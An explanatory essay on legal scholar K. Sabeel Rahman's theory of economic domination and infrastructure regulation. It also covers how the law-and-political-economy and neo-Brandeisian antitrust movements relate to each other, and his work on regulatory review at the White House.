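# K. Sabeel Rahman and the law-and-political-economy and neo-Brandeisian antitrust movements

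## Who Rahman is, and the two movements

K. Sabeel Rahman is an American legal scholar and professor at Cornell Law School who writes about democracy, regulation and economic power. His main argument is that a private firm that controls something people cannot do without has a kind of rule over them, and that the law should regulate such a firm much as it once regulated railroads and electric companies. Rahman calls the condition of the people who depend on the firm domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere arbitrarily and without accountability, whether or not anyone uses that power. A shopkeeper who reaches nearly all customers through one online marketplace is dominated in this sense even if the marketplace's owner has always treated the shop decently, because the owner could change the terms tomorrow and the shopkeeper would have no say.

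Rahman comes up in debates over technology firms because he classed internet platforms with much older services. In *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (2018) he grouped them with too-big-to-fail banks, the fight over net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike) and the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In each he found the problem of how to prevent "arbitrary and unaccountable control over basic infrastructure". He asks who can hold firms like Google or Amazon to account for their decisions, whereas antitrust lawyers usually ask whether such firms have damaged competition. This leads him to other remedies, many borrowed from public utility law.

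Two movements share much of this outlook. Law and political economy (LPE), organised from 2017, is legal scholarship that studies how law creates and distributes economic power. Rahman co-founded the LPE Project. The neo-Brandeisians, an antitrust school named after Justice Louis Brandeis, judge markets by how power is spread in them as well as by prices and output. The two movements share people and vocabulary, and understanding how they differ takes some background in antitrust and utility law.

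### The career, and a disputed title

Rahman earned a bachelor's degree, a law degree and a doctorate in political theory at Harvard, and a master's at Oxford. His work draws on his training in political theory. In *Anti-Domination and the Future of Progressive Administration*, he traces the idea of arbitrary power to a long republican tradition hostile to monarchs and tyrants. His first book, *Democracy Against Domination* (2017), applied that tradition to economic regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. He was teaching at Brooklyn Law School at the time. From 2018 to 2021 he was president of Demos, a think tank that, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *K. Sabeel Rahman*, worked against voter suppression and developed policies such as student debt relief.

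In January 2021 Rahman joined the Biden administration, at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). OIRA is part of the White House budget office, and since 1981 most federal agencies have had to send it their regulations for review before issuing them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *President Biden Nominates OIRA Administrator* (2022), the reviewers check each rule against the president's policies, examine the agency's analysis of costs and benefits for big rules, and collect the views of other departments.

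Many progressives thought OIRA blocked good regulations, and some wanted the next Democratic president to abolish it. Rahman wanted to reform it instead. Robert Kuttner (2022), in an admiring article for *The American Prospect*, traces the plan to the 2017 book, in which Rahman complained that insiders had come to dominate regulation and asked how it might draw citizens into governing. Kuttner also credits Rahman with crafting the memorandum, issued on Biden's first day, that told the office to promote social welfare, racial justice and human dignity alongside economic growth. Rahman later described the reforms that followed, in The Regulatory Review's *Modernizing Regulatory Review* (2023). The draft guidance on cost-benefit analysis asked agencies to consider how a rule would affect market concentration, and suggested that they might give a dollar's benefit to a working-class household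 more weight than the same benefit to a very rich one.

Biographies disagree about Rahman's job. The Knight Institute says he led OIRA, while Boston Review calls him its associate administrator in 2022–23. Both can be defended. Rahman started as senior counselor on 26 or 27 January 2021, depending on the source. He became associate administrator at the end of August 2022, which made him the office's top political appointee, according to Bloomberg Law's *K. Sabeel Rahman Named to Key Regulatory Post in White House* (2022). But he was never administrator, the Senate-confirmed head of OIRA, and nobody held that post for the first two years of Biden's term. Sharon Block, on leave from Harvard Law School, was acting administrator until 1 February 2022, when, as MeriTalk reported, the career official Dominic Mancini took over.

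The Roosevelt Institute's *K. Sabeel Rahman* gives his fullest title as associate administrator, "delegated the duties of the administrator". Delegation is a common way to handle a vacancy. Federal law limits how long a person may serve as acting head, but other officials can take on the duties, as the Stanford law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell explained in Government Executive's *The White House's Regulatory Office is About to Lose Its Interim Director* (2022). The arrangement presumably ended in January 2023, when Richard Revesz of New York University, whom the Senate had confirmed on 21 December, took office. Rahman therefore probably did the administrator's work for about four months. It is fair to say he led the office during that period, but saying he led it throughout 2021 to 2023 would overstate his role.

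By May 2023 Rahman had left government and returned to Brooklyn, and he has since moved to Cornell. The bookseller Books-A-Million lists his newest book, *Remaking the State*, for publication in November 2026. The book applies the argument to government itself, which he criticizes as a distant, expert-run system that ordinary people could not hold to account.

### Antitrust and the consumer welfare standard

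Antitrust law protects competition between businesses. It forbids rivals from fixing prices and firms from winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting others out, and it lets the government stop mergers that would leave too little competition. Congress passed the founding statute, the Sherman Act, in 1890, and in 1914 it added the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement with the Justice Department. The statutes are short and vague, so judges have made most of the law. When judges change their minds about the purpose of antitrust, the law can change without a vote in Congress.

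Such a change came in the 1970s. The Chicago School, a group of lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago, held that antitrust had only one legitimate goal, the welfare of consumers. Robert Bork made the case in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Under the consumer welfare standard that grew out of this argument, courts ask whether conduct harms consumers, chiefly through price, output or quality. The standard is attractive partly because courts can measure prices, whereas they have no common measure for weighing a cheaper product against the survival of small shops or a company's influence in Congress. Chicago writers also held that monopolists were less dangerous than they looked, since a firm that raised its prices would attract new rivals.

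*Unchecked Power*, a favourable review of a neo-Brandeisian book in The New Republic, gives the critics' version of what happened next. On this account, Chicago treated the theoretical possibility that a competitor might always appear as a fact, and enforcement against monopolies then withered. The Justice Department under George W. Bush brought no serious monopoly case, and in 2004 Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that merely having monopoly power, and charging monopoly prices, was lawful and even an important part of a free market. The review calls the standard a political choice presented as a neutral one, because it considers prices but not size and influence. Joshua Wright, a Republican former FTC commissioner who defends the standard, warned that giving it up would be "a monumental shift" and a dangerous one, and called those who wanted to do so the "hipster antitrust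 movement".

Members of the antitrust movement prefer to be named after Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who advised President Woodrow Wilson and sat on the Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939. Brandeis thought that great private power threatened self-government even where it was efficient, and he wanted to break up the trusts, the giant industrial combinations of the day. Theodore Roosevelt shared the fear but thought big companies could stay big if a strong federal government kept them in line. The New Republic points out that both men supported public utility regulation.

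### Public utilities and common carriers

Public utility regulation is for services where competition won't serve the public well even if antitrust law protects it. A second set of water mains beside the first is very expensive and does little for anyone, so one supplier tends to serve the whole town, and its customers can't switch. The law traditionally let the firm keep its scale and attached duties to it, such as serving everybody and charging fair prices, often with a public commission setting the rates. The energy law scholar William Boyd, whom the Roosevelt Institute quotes, describes the aim as "harnessing the power of private enterprise and directing it toward public ends".

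Common carriage, one of the oldest of these duties, requires businesses that carry goods, passengers or messages for the public to serve everyone on equal terms. For example, a railroad whose owner also owns a mine cannot refuse to carry a competing mine's coal.

This used to be a major part of legal education. Felix Frankfurter taught public utilities at Harvard for 19 years. Four law professors, Morgan Ricks, Ganesh Sitaraman, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand, recount in The Regulatory Review's *Reviving the Law of Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* (2022) that the subject nearly disappeared in the last third of the twentieth century. Both parties had come to distrust public administration and trust markets, and Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, deregulated airlines, railroads and trucking. The four professors published a casebook in 2022 to revive the field. They included subjects that earlier treatments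 had left out, such as payment systems and computer operating systems, and argued that current complaints about dominant technology platforms resemble those once made about the telegraph and the railroads. Rahman had already argued for a revival in *The New Utilities*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*.

### How the movements differ

LPE is a critique of legal thought that spans property, labour, intellectual property, administrative law and constitutional law. Its members argue that markets do not exist before law or apart from it. Legislatures and courts write the rules that decide who can exclude others and who has to accept others' terms, and LPE scholars want legal academics to stop treating the results as natural. Much of their criticism is of neoliberalism, by which they mean the view that markets are the default way to order society and should be shielded from democratic control.

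The neo-Brandeisians have a narrower and more practical aim, which is to change antitrust and the agencies that enforce it. According to The New Republic, their goals include tougher merger policy, more large prosecutions, break-ups of existing conglomerates, investigations of whole industries, and a rethinking of the consumer welfare standard. Enforcers can start on some of these before anyone revises the theory of property.

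Amazon shows the difference. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that the company used its marketplace to spot small sellers' popular products and bring out copies under its own brand. Someone applying the consumer welfare standard would look first at shoppers, who may well be paying less for the same thing. A neo-Brandeisian would look at the sellers, who depend on a competitor's marketplace, and might want to stop Amazon from both running the marketplace and selling on it. An LPE scholar could agree with all of that and still want to know which rules on contract, data and employment let Amazon reach this position, and why legal scholars thought those rules had nothing to do with power. Either camp can use a remedy from utility law, which is to treat the marketplace as a carrier and require Amazon to deal with every seller on equal terms.

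### Khan, Wu, Sitaraman and Kapczynski

Lina Khan is the best-known neo-Brandeisian. She made her name with an article on Amazon. She chaired the FTC from 15 June 2021 to 20 January 2025 (Center for Labor and Just Economy, *Antitrust and the Rule of Law*, 2026). She is now an associate professor at Columbia Law School, where she and Menand direct the Center for Law and the Economy. In July 2026 New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, also made her chair of the board of the city's Economic Development Corporation (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Appoints Veteran City Leader Anthony Shorris as President and CEO*, 2026).

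Tim Wu, also a professor at Columbia and a leading figure in the new centre's work, wrote *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), the book reviewed in The New Republic. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 as special assistant to the president for technology and competition policy. Sitaraman, who co-wrote the casebook with three others, held a chair at Vanderbilt Law School when it was published and had earlier worked for Senator Elizabeth Warren. Amy Kapczynski, a co-founder of the LPE Project, has long taught at Yale Law School and writes on intellectual property and health.

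Wu belongs with the neo-Brandeisians and Kapczynski with LPE. Khan could be placed in both. Columbia Business School's *Lina Khan* lists the antimonopoly tradition and law and political economy among the subjects she teaches and writes about. Harvard's LPE programme also co-sponsored a talk with her in February 2026, though that is weak evidence that she belongs to the movement. Sitaraman is the hardest to place because his casebook is about utility law, which both movements draw on.

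Rahman is primarily an LPE scholar. Besides co-founding the project, he sits on the board of the Association for Law and Political Economy, according to Just Security's *K. Sabeel Rahman*. He is an ally of the neo-Brandeisians on monopoly, and the Marguerite Casey Foundation lists anti-monopoly policy among his specialities. But his writing is as concerned with domination by bosses and immigration officers as with domination by monopolists. His government job at OIRA also had little to do with antitrust enforcement. OIRA does not bring cases against companies, and in those years it did not review regulations from independent agencies such as Khan's FTC.

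## Rahman's theory: from domination to control of infrastructure

Rahman's *Democracy Against Domination* explains what is wrong with unaccountable economic power in general. A group of articles from 2018 then focuses on firms that control infrastructure, where Rahman thinks the problem is worst, and proposes rules for those firms.

### The financial crisis as a problem of power

Rahman objects that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the 2008 financial crisis, left the banks' power where it was. The Act largely treated the crisis as a technical mistake. On this view, banks took risks that neither they nor their supervisors understood, so the government needed better supervisors, with better information and the authority to test whether a bank could survive a slump. But if a bank is so large that its failure would wreck the economy, the public has to rescue it, and the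 people who pay for the rescue had no say in the risks that made it necessary. Good supervision makes a disaster less likely, but those people still depend on the bank's decisions and the supervisor's skill.

Much of this comes from Brandeis. In *Monopoly Men*, a 2017 essay on technology firms that ZNetwork republished, Rahman quotes Brandeis's remark that benevolent absolutism "is an absolutism all the same". By this reasoning, a company's power can be a problem even when the company behaves well. Rahman's Logic Magazine essay, *The New Octopus*, gives two reasons why Brandeis preferred smaller firms to closely watched giants. Economic power turns easily into political power, so a giant may influence the people who are meant to control it. Competition is also a system of checks and balances, somewhat like the separation of powers in government.

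The other main influence is the philosopher John Dewey. In her review of the book for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, the law professor Rosalind Dixon says it combines Dewey's and Brandeis's ideas into a demanding idea of freedom. Roughly, people are free when they can help shape the conditions they live under, and it isn't enough that others happen to leave them alone.

Rahman describes regulation like Dodd-Frank's as managerial, meaning that agency experts monitor what firms do and correct it over time. Structural regulation limits firms' power directly, for instance by capping their size or restricting which businesses they may combine. Breaking up the largest banks would be structural, and Rahman also counts the Volcker Rule, which separates some of the riskiest trading from ordinary banking.

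Kevin Carty's review in Washington Monthly explains why Rahman prefers structural rules. An agency that deals with the same few companies for years starts to "think like the regulated", which is known as capture. A plain prohibition makes capture less likely than continuous supervision does. Managerial regulation is also easy to attack politically. If its purpose is to make markets efficient, opponents only have to persuade people that markets are more efficient without it, which is how Ronald Reagan and his allies attacked the New Deal agencies. That argument does not work against a rule meant to limit concentrated power rather than to improve efficiency.

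Carty worked on competition issues at the think tank New America and shares much of Rahman's outlook, but he thinks the division between the two kinds of regulation is too sharp. Glass-Steagall, the New Deal banking law, drew a simple line between deposit-taking banks and investment banks, but it also created bureaucracies full of experts. The Volcker Rule is another good example, since it is part of Dodd-Frank and regulators have to decide which trades it covers. Carty would treat the two kinds of regulation as ends of a spectrum, which seems right.

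### Why citizens must share in regulating

Someone still has to write and enforce structural rules, and an agency can hold arbitrary power just as a bank can. Rahman later developed this point into a theory of government agencies. He therefore wants citizens to take part in regulation. He proposes citizen juries, in which officials inform ordinary people about a policy question and ask them to debate it and draw up guidelines. He also proposes appointing advocates to speak for affected groups, such as farmers or veterans, while an agency makes its decision. Dixon stresses that Rahman would keep the experts, and that he offers the early Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as an agency that combined expertise with participation.

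Both reviewers doubt that participation can do all that Rahman asks of it. Carty points out that companies hold much of the data a citizen jury would need, and can release only the parts that suit them. Dixon worries that juries would be too slow in an emergency like that of 2008, when a rescue that came a few weeks late would have been useless. According to Dixon, the book's introduction raises the problem of emergencies but defers it.

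Dixon also asks whether everyone with an employer suffers from domination, including law professors. If domination means arbitrary interference, a worker with several other job offers is fairly safe from it, because an employer who imposes pointless restrictions will lose staff. If it means inequality between capital and labour, almost every worker is subject to it. The book doesn't settle this, but the articles that followed avoid some of the difficulty by concentrating on a smaller class of cases.

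### What makes something infrastructure

In 1858 a private gas company in Milwaukee refused to supply a shop that was already connected to its main line. The Wisconsin court ruled against the company, holding that its rules for service had to be reasonable and that it had "no right to govern the people at large". In *Infrastructural Exclusion and the Fight for the City*, Rahman (2018) treats the case as an early statement of the public utility idea. He argues that reformers were troubled less by the price of gas than by the shopkeeper's dependence on a single supplier for something he needed.

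*The New Utilities* turns this into a test with three conditions, which Rahman calls scale, necessity and vulnerability. Frank Pasquale quotes them in his Jotwell review of a draft. Scale means that the good is better or cheaper when one or a few large firms provide it, so breaking up the supplier would lose some of that benefit. Necessity means that having the good makes many other activities possible, as electricity does. Vulnerability means that people who lose access are open to exploitation or subordination. A good has to meet all three conditions. Bread is a necessity, but it fails the test because a town can have many bakers, and a customer who falls out with one can buy from another.

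In *Regulating Informational Infrastructure*, Rahman (2018) adds an account of how technology firms' power works, distinguishing transmission, gatekeeping and scoring power. Rahman argues that people overlook these forms of power because platforms look open and decentralised. Transmission power comes from carrying goods or information that others need to move, as Amazon's shipping network does. Gatekeeping power comes from controlling what people find on a platform that appears open. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, complained that Google's search engine pushed its pages down in favour of Google's own listings. Scoring power comes from producing ratings that other people use to make decisions. The credit bureau Equifax has this power because lenders rely on credit scores, and the people being scored never chose Equifax and can't leave.

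Rahman proposes three remedies. A firewall separates the essential service from the firm's other businesses. Public obligations are duties like those traditionally placed on utilities. They can forbid a firm from charging customers more because it dislikes their politics, for example, or require it to serve a neighbourhood it would rather ignore. A public option is a cheap, basic version of the service, offered by a provider that the state runs or charters, which gives people an alternative to the firm.

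### Amazon's marketplace as an illustration

Rahman calls Amazon "the modern railroad". A point-by-point comparison of Amazon and the railroads, which is not his own analysis, illustrates how the parts of his theory fit together.

Amazon's marketplace meets the scale condition fairly easily. Shoppers and sellers attract each other, and a warehouse network costs less per parcel as it gets busier. Ten small marketplaces would probably serve both groups worse. Necessity is harder to establish for shoppers, because most could buy the same things elsewhere with some inconvenience. The argument is stronger for sellers, because many small firms can reach a national market only through Amazon, and those firms have employees and suppliers of their own. Sellers are also the vulnerable group, because one whose account Amazon suspends can lose most of its income overnight, perhaps with its stock still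 in Amazon's warehouses.

Amazon has all three powers over these sellers. It delivers many of their parcels, which is transmission. It decides who may sell and whose products appear first in search results, which is gatekeeping. It also runs the star ratings and performance measures that buyers and its own systems use to assess sellers, which is scoring.

The firewall in *Monopoly Men* would stop Amazon from selling its own goods on the platform, and so remove its reason to copy what its sellers offer. (Lina Khan calls a similar proposal structural separation.) But a firewall wouldn't be enough by itself, because Amazon could give up retailing and still raise its fees or suspend a seller without explanation. Public obligations would address this by requiring Amazon to accept sellers on equal terms and give reasons when it removes one. A public option might be a basic marketplace run by the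 state or a delivery service run by the post office. This is the weakest of the three remedies in Amazon's case, since an official marketplace would be useless to sellers until shoppers came, and Rahman says that public options are not always feasible or desirable.

Nike is also a very large company, but it fails the test. It may pass on scale, because making and advertising shoes is cheaper in huge volumes. However, few other activities depend on Nike shoes, and a runner who can't get them can buy another brand. A shop that relied on Nike for half its sales would be in trouble if Nike cut it off, but such dependence alone doesn't make a supplier infrastructure. Nike might still dominate its factory workers in the sense of Rahman's book, though the remedy for that would be labour law rather than utility regulation.

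### The proposal to ban targeted advertising

In 2020 Rahman and Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham who writes on monopoly, applied the theory to how platforms earn money. They proposed that no essential communications infrastructure should rely on surveillance or be funded by targeted advertising.

Their argument starts from incentives. Facebook and Google make most of their money by selling advertisers access to particular kinds of people, so they have to collect detailed information about users, and they earn more the longer users stay. People pay attention to inflammatory material and share it, so a system designed to increase time on the site will tend to promote it. Rahman and Teachout ask readers to imagine a public library funded the same way. It would record which pages people read, put the most inflammatory books by the door and try to keep people from leaving.

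Rahman and Teachout don't object to advertising itself, which has funded newspapers since the penny press of the 1830s. A newspaper sold space to merchants who wanted to reach its readers in general, so it didn't need to track each reader, and libel law limited what it could print. They compare their ban to rate regulation, because utility commissions have long told companies how they may charge and the ban would do the same for platforms. The ban is also a structural rule in the sense of Rahman's book. Facebook was then setting up a "supreme court" to review its decisions on removing posts, which Rahman and Teachout considered managerialism by a private company because it didn't change the reasons for promoting bad material.

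Rahman and Teachout see the ban on targeted advertising as a companion to antitrust, since two or three smaller Facebooks that sold such advertising would have the same incentives as one big one. They are less persuasive on what would replace the money. They suggest modest fees and calculate that Facebook earned about $25 a year per user, from revenue of over $55 billion and some 2.2 billion users. But that is a worldwide average, and advertisers pay far more to reach an American than someone in a poor country. A flat fee would therefore either lose much of the revenue or shut out people who can't afford it, and shutting people out is a serious drawback for a service that everyone supposedly needs. Rahman and Teachout admit that the calculation is more complicated than this, and they leave open which parts of a technology company should count as a utility.

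### Is "necessity" too elastic?

The test depends heavily on necessity, because many businesses have economies of scale and vulnerability mostly follows once people need something and have few places to get it. If almost anything useful can count as necessary, the category has no clear boundary.

Rahman's own examples range from water and banking to broadband, credit scores, Google, Uber and Twitter. It is much harder to say what depended on Twitter in 2017, beyond political argument, than what depends on a town's water supply. Rahman accepts that the category is wide, and writes in *Infrastructural Exclusion* that his view implies treating other goods as necessities. There is precedent for a wide category, since Progressive Era reformers applied public utility ideas to milk and ice. Pasquale defends it by arguing that the list will always be partly a political matter, which lawmakers revise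 as technology and public opinion change.

That approach is reasonable for a legislature, and it fits Rahman's belief that citizens should decide such things. It suits courts and companies less well. A firm can't tell from the test whether it will become a utility next year, and it might invest less as a result.

### Does common carriage fit a search engine?

Christopher Yoo, a law professor who writes on telecommunications, doubts that common carriage suits products that aren't uniform commodities. A railroad can carry every mine's coal on the same terms because one ton of coal is much like another. A search engine, however, is useful only because it ranks some web pages above others.

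Rahman doesn't seem to have answered Yoo directly, but *Monopoly Men* suggests a partial reply, since its version of search neutrality doesn't require equal ranking. He wants standards for when a search engine may remove a site, and controls on results that look neutral but favour companies that have paid. Those rules are workable, but they fall well short of common carriage, and a regulator couldn't use them to determine whether Google ranked Yelp low out of self-interest or because users preferred something else. In Amazon's case, Yoo's objection has force against a duty of equal ranking but very little against a duty of equal access to warehouses and delivery, where the service is much the same for everyone.

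### Who regulates the regulators?

Adam Thierer, a critic of treating social media as a public utility, argues that companies capture utility regulators and that such regulation protects established firms from new competitors. Rahman can hardly dismiss the argument about capture, since he has used it himself against managerial regulation. The example of Arizona in Carty's review should also worry him. The state elects its utility commissioners, which seems like the democratic control he favours, but energy companies with opposing interests have spent heavily to elect the candidates they prefer.

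*Infrastructural Exclusion* acknowledges such failures. In Flint, after a state-appointed emergency manager had taken over from elected officials, the city tried to save money by not adding the chemicals to its river water that stop old pipes from corroding, and lead got into the supply. For months the state's environmental agency insisted that the water was safe, but it had tested mainly newer homes, which were less likely to have lead pipes. In Bayonne, New Jersey, a private equity firm paid for improvements to the water system, and rates rose 28 percent. The city had meant to oversee the firm but closed its oversight office for lack of money and staff.

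Rahman concludes that utilities need better internal accountability, and suggests giving users seats on advisory bodies or setting up offices to represent consumers. He concedes that most water districts are obscure and that residents seldom watch them unless something has gone badly wrong. His stronger answer, from the book, is to use simple prohibitions where possible. This works for firewalls and the advertising ban, but much less well for public obligations, because somebody has to decide whether a fee is fair or a suspension was justified. For platforms, Rahman has even proposed new agencies with experts in data, law, ethics and sociology, which is very close to the managerial regulation he criticises. The proposal is in a passage of *The New Octopus* that appears in P2P Foundation's *Technological Power in the Networked Age*.

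Rahman doesn't appear to have dealt at any length with the risk that regulation will protect incumbents. If lawmakers accept that a service needs a dominant firm and write detailed duties for it, a small rival may find those duties too expensive to meet. A public option would at least give the dominant firm one competitor.

### Natural monopoly as a rival explanation

The traditional reason for utility regulation was natural monopoly, which exists when one supplier can meet all the demand more cheaply than several could. Rahman wanted to keep the spirit of the utility tradition but replace this criterion with his own. Tyler McNish argues in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* (2026) that this was a mistake.

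McNish argues that without the older idea reformers can't explain why some firms deserve special rules. Government lawyers object to the way Apple and Google choose which apps to allow in their stores, yet Costco also chooses what to put on its shelves. If the law should make Google share its index of the web with competitors, why shouldn't Tesla have to share the chassis of its electric car? He proposes five conditions for regulating something as a natural monopoly:

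- It has economies of scale, or network effects, that don't run out as it grows.
- Competing versions of it would be nearly the same.
- The owner can separate it from the parts of the business where competition works.
- It has looked like a natural monopoly for a good while.
- Regulating it would serve an important social purpose.

He applies these to particular assets, not whole companies. Google's index might qualify, because one list of what is on the web is much like another, but its ranking algorithm would not, because people could reasonably prefer different ones. Competitors could then build their own search engines on a shared index. In September 2025, a federal court ordered Google to share some index data. Sharing only the index also answers Yoo's objection better than search neutrality does, because it applies utility rules only to the uniform part of the product and leaves the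 rest to competition.

Rahman has apparently not replied to McNish, but his earlier work suggests where he would disagree. The credit bureaus are probably his best example. Several of them compete, so it's hard to call any one a natural monopoly, but they compete for lenders' business, which doesn't help a person with a wrong score. Large banks raise the same difficulty, because the public has to rescue them whether or not one bank could serve the whole market more cheaply. McNish's test is the better guide to which part of Google or Amazon the law should open up, and under it Rahman could not have classed Twitter with water utilities. But it would exclude some of the firms that originally worried Rahman, and its last condition, social purpose, requires much the same political judgement as his "necessity".

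## The critique of neoliberal law and Rahman's work in the LPE Project

In his proposals for platforms, Rahman assumes that law helped create these firms' power and can therefore change it. The LPE Project began with a complaint that American law schools had stopped teaching students to see law this way.

### A seminar, a blog and a grant

Ten days after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, Amy Kapczynski met five Yale law students, including Lina Khan. The students felt that their courses separated questions about markets from questions about who holds power, and they wanted a new course. The New Journal's *Left-Wing at Yale Law* recounts that seventeen students took the first seminar in January 2017 and that a blog followed in October. In 2019 the Hewlett Foundation gave $610,000, enough to hire an executive director and formally launch the LPE Project. The students objected to law and economics,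 a school of thought that uses economics to analyse legal rules. It had much richer backers, and the Olin Foundation alone spent $68 million on it.

Accounts differ on whether Rahman helped found the LPE blog. The New Journal names Kapczynski, David Singh Grewal and Jedediah Purdy as its founders and the writers of its opening statement. In their 2020 article, Rahman and those three wrote that all four had helped found it, along with students. The article also gave their joint account of what LPE was for. By June 2018, Rahman was writing for the blog about how to design institutions that would check technology firms.

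### How legal thought split in two

In *Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework*, Britton-Purdy, Grewal and colleagues argue that from the 1970s American legal thought separated economic from political questions, a division they call the Twentieth-Century Synthesis. Efficiency became the goal in fields that seemed to be about the economy, such as contracts, property, antitrust and corporate law. Fields that seemed to be about politics, above all constitutional law, still dealt with coercion and equality but left out economic power.

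In the economic fields, efficiency usually meant wealth maximisation, under which a good should go to whoever would pay the most for it. Rahman and his three co-authors point out that this could justify taking bread from a starving man and giving it to a rich one who is slightly hungry, because only the rich man can pay. A student quoted in The New Journal ran into the same problem on his first day of law school. The class was discussing a farmer who had sold his farm while drunk and wanted it back, and the professor said that if the farmer valued it more than the buyer did, he could buy it back. The student asked what would happen if the farmer didn't have the money. By his account, the professor replied that the theory wouldn't work if you thought about that.

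Much of this reasoning goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a factory's smoke bothers a neighbour, and the two can bargain easily. If clean air is worth more to her than the smoke is to the factory, the smoke will stop whichever of them has the legal right. She gets clean air for nothing if she has the right, and must pay the factory for it if she doesn't. The two outcomes are equally efficient, but the second leaves her poorer. Britton-Purdy and colleagues think lawyers learned to treat that difference as outside their field. The standard defence is that governments should redistribute through taxes, since also doing it through property or contract rules would distort the economy twice.

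In public law, most of the change came from the Supreme Court. In 1973 it allowed school funding to vary with the wealth of the district and refused to give the poor special constitutional protection as a class. From 1976 it generally required proof that officials meant to discriminate, so a policy could stand even if it predictably left Black citizens worse off. Over the same decades the Court relied on free speech to strike down limits on campaign spending and, in 2011, a law restricting the sale of doctors' prescription records. Rahman and his three co-authors call this encasement, meaning that the law shields economic power from democratic change. They also identify a third element, the suspicion that any law about economic distribution is the work of some interest group.

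They give a charitable explanation of why so many people accepted all this. From the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, growth was strong and most households shared in it, so it was plausible that further growth would benefit everyone. Law and economics became dominant just as those conditions were ending.

### Three changes of question

The article proposes three shifts. The first, from efficiency to power, revives the work of Robert Hale, a lawyer and economist who wrote in the first half of the twentieth century. Hale described economic life as mutual coercion. Property law determines whose permission people need to eat or find shelter, and owners can demand better terms the longer they can wait. On this view, the state has already intervened in every market by deciding who owns what, and a lawyer should ask who has power in a transaction and whether they ought to have it.

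The shift from neutrality to equality concerns how people should bargain. People can get others to cooperate by threatening violence, by threatening to withhold things those others need, or by offering them something worthwhile. The law forbids violence, but most bargaining relies on the threat to withhold what people need. If the state guaranteed food, housing and a basic income, nobody could use hunger as a bargaining tool, and more agreements would be based on worthwhile offers.

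The article uses "antipolitics" to mean the habit of leaving economic questions to markets, judges and technical experts. It argues for democracy instead, so that people who live under an economic order can hold its makers to account. For instance, workers might help run the boards that set wages, and residents might run zoning boards. Democracy and equality can conflict, because voters sometimes choose policies that leave workers weaker. The article advocates both but gives no rule for choosing between them.

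### Uber drivers and price-fixing

The article's first worked example is antitrust. Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, so antitrust law treats each of them as a small business. If the drivers agree on a minimum fare, they are competitors fixing prices. Uber can set fares for all of them because the law allows firms much more room to coordinate. An efficiency analysis would examine whether passengers pay less under this arrangement. Britton-Purdy and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Sanjukta Paul, ask why the law gives the company the right to coordinate and denies it to the drivers. A legislature could assign that right differently, and they think it should at least treat the assignment as a decision.

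The example reveals a hidden choice, which is what LPE does best, but it doesn't show that economists overlook the problem. The article cites economic research on employers' power to hold down wages, and an economist could use that research to defend the drivers on grounds of efficiency.

### Kapczynski on information companies

Also in 2020, Kapczynski applied the approach to technology in *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, a review of two books. One, Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, describes Google and Facebook as operating in a lawless space. Kapczynski builds on the other, by the legal scholar Julie Cohen, to reply that these companies depend on law.

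Kapczynski begins by observing that data is among these companies' most valuable resources, yet nobody owns it in the usual sense because copyright does not cover facts. Algorithms, too, are hard to patent. She argues that companies control both through contract and trade secret law. Trade secret law protects almost any valuable information that a firm takes reasonable care to keep confidential. Neither contract nor trade secret law gives the firm ordinary property rights, but together they give it much of the practical control that an owner would have. Her later article *The Public History of Trade Secrets* (2022) adds that trade secret law was once about fair competition and commercial morality, and that lawyers only later recast it as a form of intellectual property.

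She then asks what would happen if a legislature tried to take some of that control away. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring disclosure of cigarette ingredients, treating the recipes as property that the state could not publish without compensation. Another federal court held that Google's search rankings were opinions protected as free speech. The trade agreement that replaced NAFTA bars its members from requiring companies to keep data on local computers. Companies can use both rulings and the trade agreement against future regulation.

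Rahman and Kapczynski agree on a good deal, and she cites *The New Utilities* in support of her view that platforms' power depends on law. But Rahman starts with what people depend on and which duties the firm supplying it should have, while Kapczynski starts with the legal rights that gave the firm its position, and so with which rights the law might narrow. Her work also exposes a weakness in his. A rule on how Google ranks Yelp would be a public obligation in Rahman's scheme, but Google could answer that its rankings are speech and its methods are trade secrets. A firewall is probably safer, because it restricts which businesses a company may own and doesn't require it to publish or disclose anything. Kapczynski offers less of a programme and concludes that no single law will bring these companies under democratic control.

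### Cost-benefit analysis at the White House

The 2020 article also criticized cost-benefit analysis, arguing that administrations since Reagan's had used it to block any rule that failed a market test of value. Nine months later, Rahman went to work at OIRA, the White House office that oversees such analysis.

An agency proposing a major rule has to estimate the rule's costs and benefits in dollars. If the rule prevents illness, analysts must price the illness, often by estimating what people would pay to avoid it. This measure is close to the one the article condemned. A poor family would pay less than a rich one for the same clean air because it has less money, so simply adding up these amounts gives the poor family's health less weight.

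On 6 April 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14094, which told agencies to consider who gains and who loses from a rule. The order reserved the most rigorous analysis for rules with an annual effect of at least $200 million, up from $100 million, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Modernizing Regulatory Review Actions*. OIRA also published a draft revision of Circular A-4, the government's manual for these analyses, unchanged since 2003. The revision covered, among other topics, future effects, effects that are hard to express in money, and the distribution of gains and losses (Revesz 2023, *Strengthening America by Modernizing Regulatory Review and Information Policy*).

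Weighting gains by income, as the draft suggested, can reverse a result. Suppose a rule costs wealthy shareholders $110 million and saves poor tenants $100 million, so it fails the ordinary test by $10 million. If a dollar to the tenants counts one and a half times as much as a dollar to the shareholders, the benefit becomes $150 million and the rule passes. This largely answers the objection about bread. But experts still do the calculations and choose the weights, so weighting does less for the article's third aim, democracy. In separate guidance that July, agencies were asked to consult the public earlier.

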